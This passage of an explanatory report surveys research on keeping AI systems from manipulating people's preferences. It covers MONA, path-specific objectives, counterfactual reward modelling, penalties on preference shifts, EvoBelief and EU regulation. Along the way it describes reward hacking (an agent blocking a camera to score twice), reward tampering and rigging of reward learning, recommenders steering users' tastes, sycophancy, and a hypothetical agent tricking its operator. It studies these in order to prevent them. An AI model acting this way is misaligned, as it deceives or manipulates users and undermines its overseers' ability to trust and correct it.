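The protection disappears if the approval depends on results. When the researchers computed the approval by letting a frozen model finish the loan task and scoring the decision, the smuggling came back. A company would also restore the long horizon if it approved today's recommendations according to whether users were still active a month later. Selecting between versions of a system might restore it too, as population-based training did.

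A real overseer would also make mistakes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines this in a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the data released with the original work, agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while MONA agents with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained classifier. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may not have learned enough to do the task or to cheat.

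#### Influence that pays at once

A short horizon leaves an incentive for influence that is rewarded immediately, such as sycophancy or clickbait. A longer horizon adds incentives for slower kinds of influence, so Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

*Decoupled approval*, described in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), addresses one kind of immediate influence. The agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, which it samples separately. If the action it takes corrupts the feedback, the benefit goes to the other action, so the corrupting one gains no advantage in training. This would not prevent sycophancy, because people may approve of a flattering answer even if the assistant never sends it.

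Relying on an overseer's foresight also rules out good plans that no overseer understands. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have struggled to learn that move. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' cheating.

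### Path-specific objectives

A short horizon discards every delayed reward, including those that don't come from influencing anyone. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose discarding only the rewards that come from changing the person. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what that part should be like and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example.

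The method computes an action's reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action. If $Z_a$ is the course of a reader's preferences after action $a$, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected value of $U(a, Z_a)$. A path-specific objective replaces this with

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $\bar a$ is the default, such as recommending at random. The action still affects the score directly, but not through the reader's preferences.

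In the horizon example, the reader would have stayed lukewarm about the topic without the pushing, so pushing scores 0.3 at every step. Over 30 steps that comes to 9, against 15 for varied content. The reader would actually have clicked 21.5 times, but the extra 12.5 clicks don't count. Varied content scores higher however far ahead the recommender looks.

The recommender can still respond to changes it did not set out to cause. The researchers illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and an ordinary agent pushes them into a river to get past. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate computes its reward as if the person were still on the path. The short route then earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person ends up in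 the river by accident, the agent takes the short route.

The new objective is guaranteed to give the system no incentive to control the delicate state, because it cuts every path from the action to that state.

#### Forecasting what would have happened

Nobody can observe how a reader's tastes would have developed without the system's influence, so the designer needs a causal model of the reader to estimate this. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do so. The most principled is to simulate how the reader's tastes would develop under a trusted default policy. A designer who cannot do that can use a rule for how tastes usually drift, or assume they stay as they are now.

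A trial that withholds the recommender from some readers would help but would not be enough. Suppose good recommendations make a reader visit more often, and visits affect both her clicks and her tastes. The objective counts clicks using her actual visits, but forecasts her tastes using the visits she would have made under the default. A trial can't observe both for the same reader. The researchers note that, beyond single-step effects, experiments cannot identify these quantities without further assumptions, although a simulator can calculate them.

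A wrong forecast can bring the incentive back. Suppose the causal model wrongly predicts that the reader would have grown to love the topic after five steps anyway. From the sixth step, the objective credits the recommender with 0.8 for showing the topic, so the recommender shows it. Five steps later the reader does love the topic, and the forecast looks correct. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also uses a counterfactual baseline, but to cap how far preferences may shift.

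#### Influence by accident

A system with no incentive to change people may still change them as a side effect. If the reader already clicked on the topic 60% of the time, the recommender would show it for those clicks alone. If constant exposure then turned her into a fanatic, the objective would neither reward nor penalise that. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require *stability*, meaning that side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to be bad. They say that proving stability is an open problem.

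They tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site. Across 100 runs, all three ways of filling in the missing course slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. They added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping ended with more drift than it had at first. None of the methods stopped the drift, because the simulation's rules produce it even when recommendations are random.

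The method also doesn't count welcome change as a benefit. If the beginner would never have come to like cooking without the course, every lesson scores 0.3, however long the horizon.

### Reward learning that the system cannot steer

A system that has to find out what people want while it is already acting on them can gain by influencing the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will pursue whichever career a parent recommends. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother and so, in effect, chooses the goal.

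#### Riggable and influenceable learning

A learning process assigns a probability $P(R \mid h)$ to each possible reward function $R$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is *unriggable* if the average reward function it leads to,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid \pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, from any point onwards. Otherwise it is *riggable*. A stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the probabilities of the reward functions depend only on facts about the world, $\mu$, which the agent can discover but not alter:

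$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid \mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The same rule, "do what the parent you asked says", can fall into any of these classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The parents agree, but on an unknown career** | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
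| **Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss** | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| **The mother will say banker, the father doctor** | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

With separate coin tosses, the child can't favour either career on average. But if the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the career.

This weaker protection can fail badly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. The program reverses the rule anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

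A riggable process can even make an agent choose an option that is worse by every standard it might adopt. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career the child ends up with, the child still asks her, because the resulting reward of 9 is more than the 1 from being told to become a doctor.

#### Counterfactual reward modelling

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the remedy with an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. This agent can forge the message. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging the message.

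*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies this to reward functions that people update over time. The designer picks a fixed, safe policy that should have little influence on the user. The agent predicts which reward function the user's feedback would have produced if the agent had followed that policy, and maximises that reward function in the real world.

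Suppose the recommender from the horizon example has to ask the reader what she wants, and then earns clicks only for providing it. If it asks at once, she says variety, which is worth 0.5 a step, and it earns 15 over 30 steps. If it pushes the topic for five steps first, she asks for the topic, which is worth 0.8 a step, and it earns 21.5. Now suppose the goal is instead a prediction of what she would ask for under a safe policy. If that policy is to ask at once, the goal is variety whatever the recommender does, so pushing can no longer earn it the 0.8. If the policy is to ask her again every month, the prediction can include changes of mind she would have had without any pushing.

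Everitt and colleagues show that the only reason such an agent could have to influence the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. The result requires, among other things, that the stored reward function does not itself affect the world.

Armstrong and colleagues compared ordinary and counterfactual learners on a grid of 12 squares, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. They defined the mother's answer as correct and trained each learner 1,000 times:

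- When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary learner walked to the mother for an answer it could already predict, and earned 9.5. The counterfactual learner went straight to the money and earned 9.9.
- When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided asking and took the money. It valued this at 4.9, but by the correct standard it earned −0.1. The counterfactual learner earned 0.9.
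- When each answer was a coin toss, the ordinary learner asked the father because he was closer. It earned 2.45 by the mother's standard, and the counterfactual learner earned 5.0.

The counterfactual learner did well partly because its safe default policy was to ask the mother, whose answer the researchers had declared correct. In practice, someone would have to decide whom that policy should ask, and when.

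An agent prevented from steering what it learns about a user's preferences may still seek that information in harmful ways. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to learn those preferences sooner. It may also ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if a reader changes her mind because of something she learned from the real recommender, the prediction of her feedback under the safe policy may leave that out.

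Removing the incentive to change people conflicts with keeping a system correctable. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle a lot beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest letting people change the learning process but having the agent plan as if it will stay the same, so that the agent has no reason to resist the changes.

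### What developers must know in advance

Short horizons require the least knowledge from developers. They have to estimate how soon influencing people could increase the system's reward, and if they are unsure, they can set the horizon to a single step. MONA also needs an overseer who can judge an action before seeing its results. For a path-specific objective, developers must decide which parts of a person's mind are delicate, measure them, and forecast how they would have developed without the system's influence. Counterfactual reward modelling requires a safe policy and a forecast of what people would have said under it.

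Developers would also notice some mistakes more easily than others. A horizon that is too short makes a system visibly less useful, whereas a wrong counterfactual forecast can reward a system for influencing people while the records look normal. This is a reason to prefer short horizons where influence takes a long time to produce reward. MONA is also the only one of these designs tested here with a language model. Path-specific objectives were tested on the ice-cream problem, which has only three possible actions, and on a simulated news service, while counterfactual learning was tested on a small grid.

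Even a correct objective doesn't determine how a trained agent will behave. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes an agent confined with a human operator so that affecting the outside world cannot raise its reward. The agent's world model must also reflect this. The model might correctly predict the results of everything the agent normally does and still be wrong about something it has never tried, such as tricking the operator into starting some process after leaving the room. Like the seller who had never charged the low price, the agent would have no data to correct the mistake, but the agent's mistake might lead it to try the untested action.

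## Safeguards that limit the change or make the model easier to revise

A path-specific objective does not reward a recommender for clicks it gains by changing its readers' preferences. Alternatively, a developer can still reward those clicks but penalize the recommender for the change. The developer must then estimate, preferably before release, how far the recommender would shift people's preferences.

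### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to estimate how a recommender system would shift users' preferences and to set a penalty for those shifts. Russell later cited the paper's simulations to the US Senate.

A platform's logs show which items people saw and which they chose, but not what they wanted. The researchers train a neural network to estimate a person's current preferences from that history. A fixed formula, the *choice model*, turns the estimate into a prediction of what the person will pick from the next list, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match people's actual choices. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the researchers then run a loop:

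1. The network estimates the person's preferences from their history.
2. The new recommender produces a list.
3. The choice model picks an item from it, as the person might.
4. The list and the choice join the history, and the loop starts again.

The researchers don't try to define harmful changes. They name a few *safe shifts*, which are courses of development they trust, and treat anything far from these as suspect. In one safe shift, the person's preferences stay at their starting point $u_0$. In the other, they develop as they would if the person saw random recommendations, giving $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ at step $t$. The penalised objective is

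$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t+\nu_1\,x_t^\top u_0+\nu_2\,x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the item the person picks and $u_t$ is what they prefer by then. The first term is ordinary engagement. The other two measure how much the same items would have appealed to the person under each safe shift, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the weights on them.

In the horizon example, pushing one topic gets 21.5 clicks over 30 steps, but the same items would have got only 9 under the reader's original tastes. If a random feed would have left her tastes unchanged, the third term is also 9. Varied content gets 15 on all three terms. With both weights at 1, varied content scores 45 and pushing scores 39.5, but with both at 0.5, pushing scores higher, at 30.5 to 30. So a penalty, unlike a path-specific objective, works only if it is large enough.

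#### The simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, starting near 130°. The users drifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers also made users' choices less random around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting preferences towards those directions. This builds in Russell's claim that predictable users are more profitable, so the results can't be evidence for it.

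The researchers first trained recommenders directly on these users, with equal weights on the three terms:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Myopic, no penalty** | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| **Long horizon, no penalty** | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| **Myopic, with penalty** | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
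| **Long horizon, with penalty** | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users into one region of the circle. The myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The penalty kept users closer to both safe shifts, but it cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but it might matter more to a company that depends on engagement.

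A real platform could train this way only by experimenting on its customers, so the researchers repeated the training inside the learned user model. They had trained this model on 7,500 histories of ten choices each. When they tested the resulting recommenders on the original simulated users, the penalised one reached a total of 15.52, almost as high as before, and the unpenalised one reached 3.36.

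#### Trusting the user model

The user model overestimated the total for the unpenalised recommender, which most needed scrutiny, at 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised recommender, 15.15, was nearly right. The estimates still ranked the two correctly, so a company could have used them to tell which was safer. But a company that approved any recommender with an estimate above 5 would have released the unpenalised one by mistake.

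A likely reason is that a recommender that changes people greatly creates histories unlike any in the logs. Carroll and colleagues hope that logs from many different recommenders would help. But one company's past recommenders were probably all optimized for engagement, and they may already have changed the people in its logs. To address the second problem, the researchers suggest working backwards from each person's later choices to estimate their starting point.

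The method also depends on the choice model, which the designer has to assume. When the researchers deliberately used a wrong one, the estimates of preferences stayed fairly good, and the mistake was partly detectable because the model predicted people's choices less well. But a wrong model won't always predict worse. If someone clicks on political posts because they make him angry, a model that treats his clicks as a sign of enjoyment could predict them as well as one that treats them as a sign of irritation.

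#### Choosing the baseline

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a recommender with a person who could see everything available and choose freely. In practice, they use random recommendations instead, but a random feed also influences people. If most uploads are about celebrities, most of the feed will be too. In their simulation, random recommendations shifted users' preferences in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders.

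In their later work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues use a system that does nothing as the baseline, but they concede that this baseline is hard to define in practice. On an app that consists entirely of recommendations, doing nothing would mean showing a blank screen. They advise more caution about influence where the baseline is hardest to define.

*Constructive Alignment* lets the baseline depend on the setting, so that a designer might compare an AI tutor with a human one. It sets limits on the gap between a person's expected preferences $\theta_t$ under the system's policy $\pi$ and under the baseline $\pi_0$,

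$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. One limit applies to the gap at each step and another, the influence budget, to its sum over time.

The rule's formula compares averages, so a system equally likely to push a moderate reader to the far left or the far right could register as having no influence. Its budget adds up the gap at every step, so a lasting change keeps using it up. If a cookery course permanently raises someone's liking for cooking by 0.1, it exhausts a budget of 3 after 30 steps, even if she is delighted with the change. The paper leaves the distance, the baseline and the limits for others to choose, and it acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline is wrong for someone already on a harmful path, such as a person with an addiction.

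A simpler safeguard limits what people see and needs no model of their preferences. *Why recommender systems need diversity* describes a recommender whose score rewards variety in emotional tone, subject and political viewpoint. Its lists scored 0.60 on a measure of variety, compared with 0.30 to 0.50 for other methods, with similar accuracy (0.73 compared with 0.72 to 0.75). This could counter the narrowing of each person's feed, but it could also make people more alike, as happened when Ana, Ben and Cara all got the same mix of songs. The figures don't measure what people came to want.

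### Preferences about preferences

Some welcome changes count as harm under any baseline. Ashton and Franklin criticize the random-feed baseline for this, which is one reason they want recommenders to learn users' meta-preferences. They also distinguish what people want to become from how they want to get there. Someone might be happy to develop a taste for opera by attending performances but object to an app that engineered the same taste without permission.

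One proposed safeguard is for a recommender to tell people what it has inferred about them. If it has concluded from a few clicks that a user loves 1970s musicals, she can say whether she recognises that taste as her own.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that asking what a person would want if they were fully informed, under no pressure and given time to reflect does not avoid meta-preferences, because these conditions are meta-preferences themselves. Someone who relies on them prefers the judgement of their calm, informed self, but a person might instead want to stay loyal to a football club without weighing up the reasons.

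The informed-self standard also gives no answer when a person's preferences change without the person learning anything. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that when preferences merely drift, the later ones are no better informed than the earlier ones. More facts won't settle which should count.

The case for consulting meta-preferences is strong, but treating them as the final authority is risky. A recommender may try to change them, and simply asking about them can affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate instead of its death rate, although the two carried the same information. A platform that has to ask users for permission also chooses how to word the question, so it could influence their answer. Recording people's meta-preferences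 before they start using a system would protect the answers from the system's influence, but the record would go out of date.

A test that doesn't depend on approval can offer some protection. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that a system should not increase the factual errors on which people's preferences rest. Nudging Diana to exercise passes this test, but turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist fails it, even if he is pleased afterwards. Bob's conversion would pass another of the paper's proposed tests, which is whether people endorse the outcome at the end. The test for factual errors can't detect a pure change of taste, such as losing patience with long films.

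### Making the model easier to revise

These limits all restrict what a system does to people. A system may also act badly because its model is wrong and nothing corrects it, and the remedy in that case is to improve how the model is revised.

Widening the class of models an agent can consider is sometimes a sufficient safeguard. The agent then has less reason to seek out or create a niche it can predict, and the assistant in *Epistemic Traps* no longer has to assume that users who like agreement must dislike correction. But a wider class doesn't help the seller who never tried the low price, because she needs to know which of her beliefs she has tested.

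An agent that tracks the uncertainty in its estimates can use it to decide where to gather more data. After three weeks of a feed that favours the leading genre, Ana's music app has shown her 96 folk songs and 4 jazz songs, and she has played half of the songs in each genre. Both estimates of her taste are 50%, but the standard error is about 5 percentage points for folk and 25 for jazz. An app that stores only the two averages can't detect this difference, but one that also stores the uncertainty could offer her more jazz for a week, with little harm if she turns out not to like it.

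#### EvoBelief

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds these habits into agents that run on language models. The language model stays frozen, and everything the agent learns about its surroundings goes into a separate, readable list of rules. Each rule gives the result $Y$ that action $A$ will produce under condition $C$.

In one illustration, an agent believes that a compound is stable up to 120 °C, heats it to 100 °C and finds that it has decomposed. The cause might be the temperature, the heating time or the vessel, so the agent keeps all three hypotheses and looks for evidence that distinguishes between them. It can wait for an ordinary task to provide that evidence, or run an experiment if the result could change a decision. Before starting an experiment, it specifies what would count for and against each hypothesis.

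A hypothesis can't guide the agent's plans until enough separate episodes, objects and tests support it. The surprise that suggested the hypothesis isn't sufficient. A success that the agent achieved by following a rule also doesn't count as new support for that rule. This guards against the kind of evidence that kept the tribe performing its ritual. When a counterexample turns up, the agent narrows the rule to the cases that still have support, suspends it, or eventually retires it.

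Earlier systems covered parts of this cycle. WALL-E derives rules from past experience and keeps those that correct the most prediction errors. WorldEvolver updates a memory of facts and events when its predictions fail. According to Wang and colleagues, these systems lacked a complete process for validating new rules and withdrawing old ones.

The researchers tested EvoBelief on four sets of text-based tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. For comparison they ran a matched agent that could not use learned rules:

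- **Household tasks (ALFWorld).** With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief succeeded at 76% of tasks and the matched agent at 45%. When every agent also had a memory of past events, the figures were 77% and 55%, and WorldEvolver reached 72%.
- **School science (ScienceWorld).** With GPT-5.4 and no such memory, EvoBelief succeeded at 71% and the matched agent at 53%.
- **A world that changes without warning (MiniGrid).** The agent had to open a locked door and lift a box, and halfway through the 40 episodes a different key began to work. In the version where the box could be lifted only with the door shut, EvoBelief solved 62% of episodes before the switch and 95% after it. The matched agent solved none.
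- **Scientific discovery (DiscoveryWorld).** In one task the agent had to work out how a property of a crystal determined the right setting for a reactor. EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 standard versions and 7 of 12 harder ones, and none of the three other agents completed any. In another task, about plant nutrients, its lead in completed tasks over the best rival was too small to be conclusive.

In one household task, both agents had to cool a mug, and the fridge was across the kitchen. The matched agent tried to cool the mug from where it stood, which did nothing, and it had not succeeded when it reached its limit of 50 decisions. EvoBelief had already learned from its experience with bread and lettuce that it had to be standing at the open fridge, so it walked there first and finished in ten decisions.

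In the changing world, EvoBelief did no better than the matched agent once the researchers stopped it from running experiments. Passive observation never gave the crucial rules enough independent support, as the theory of self-confirming beliefs would suggest.

An experiment on a person may cause harm, unlike one on a door. Wang and colleagues note that outside text worlds, experiments can be costly or irreversible, and that random outcomes would require statistical tests instead of simple counts. Testing whether a reader would enjoy extreme political videos means showing her some, which might change whether she enjoys them.

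### When a better model makes influence easier

Better revision does not help when the reward favours changing people. Suppose the recommender in the horizon example has a model that wrongly treats the reader's tastes as fixed. The model predicts no gain from trying to change them, so the recommender leaves them alone. If testing corrects this error, changing her tastes becomes the better plan for a system that looks 30 steps ahead. EvoBelief's procedure could confirm a rule such as "Five recommendations of this topic will make her like it."

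In simulations, Carroll and colleagues used the same learned user model to train recommenders with and without the penalty. The recommender trained without the penalty learned to move users away from their original preferences, and it did this to simulated users who were not in its training data. The user model was therefore accurate enough to support the penalty, but also to train a recommender in the behaviour the penalty was meant to prevent.

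### Legal limits in the European Union

The law can restrict an AI system's influence on people, whether that influence comes from the system's objective or from its mistakes. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to make a decision that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

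WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to enforce the rules on prohibited practices. AI Law Wiki's *News EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* had recorded no formal enforcement action under those rules by the middle of the year. Two further bans took effect on 2 December. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that they cover AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content and child sexual abuse material, so they don't extend the rules on manipulation.

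The ban covers harmful decisions, not changes in what people want, so a feed that slowly changed someone's tastes with ordinary, truthful videos would probably fall outside it. Even a shift in opinion that has been measured, like the one on X, would be hard to link to significant harm to any particular person.

#### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests.

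People have to be able to find that version. On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled in a case that the campaign group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta because the option was hard to find and permanently save on Facebook and Instagram. According to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), Meta appealed but changed the design for Dutch users in January 2026. In March, the digital rights network EDRi (2026) complained to the Belgian regulator that YouTube's interface steers people towards its profiled feed.

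A feed without profiling can still narrow or change what people want, for example by showing everyone the same popular videos. A long-horizon recommender could also push one topic to all its users without using individual data, if that raised clicks overall. Switching feeds doesn't undo earlier changes, such as the new accounts that X's algorithm led people to follow. The requirement also doesn't cover smaller apps, or chatbots that aren't part of a very large platform or search engine.

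#### The case against TikTok

Other parts of the Act address the feedback loop more directly. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had done neither adequately for its "For You" feed, which can keep showing people similar videos about sadness or body image. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

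The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' explicit preferences (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

Dropping viewing time as a reward would remove one incentive for the feed to keep people absorbed. This would help most where people watch things they would rather not see, because they could say so and the feed would have to respond. It would help less if the feed had already changed what they ask for, as with the converted Bob.
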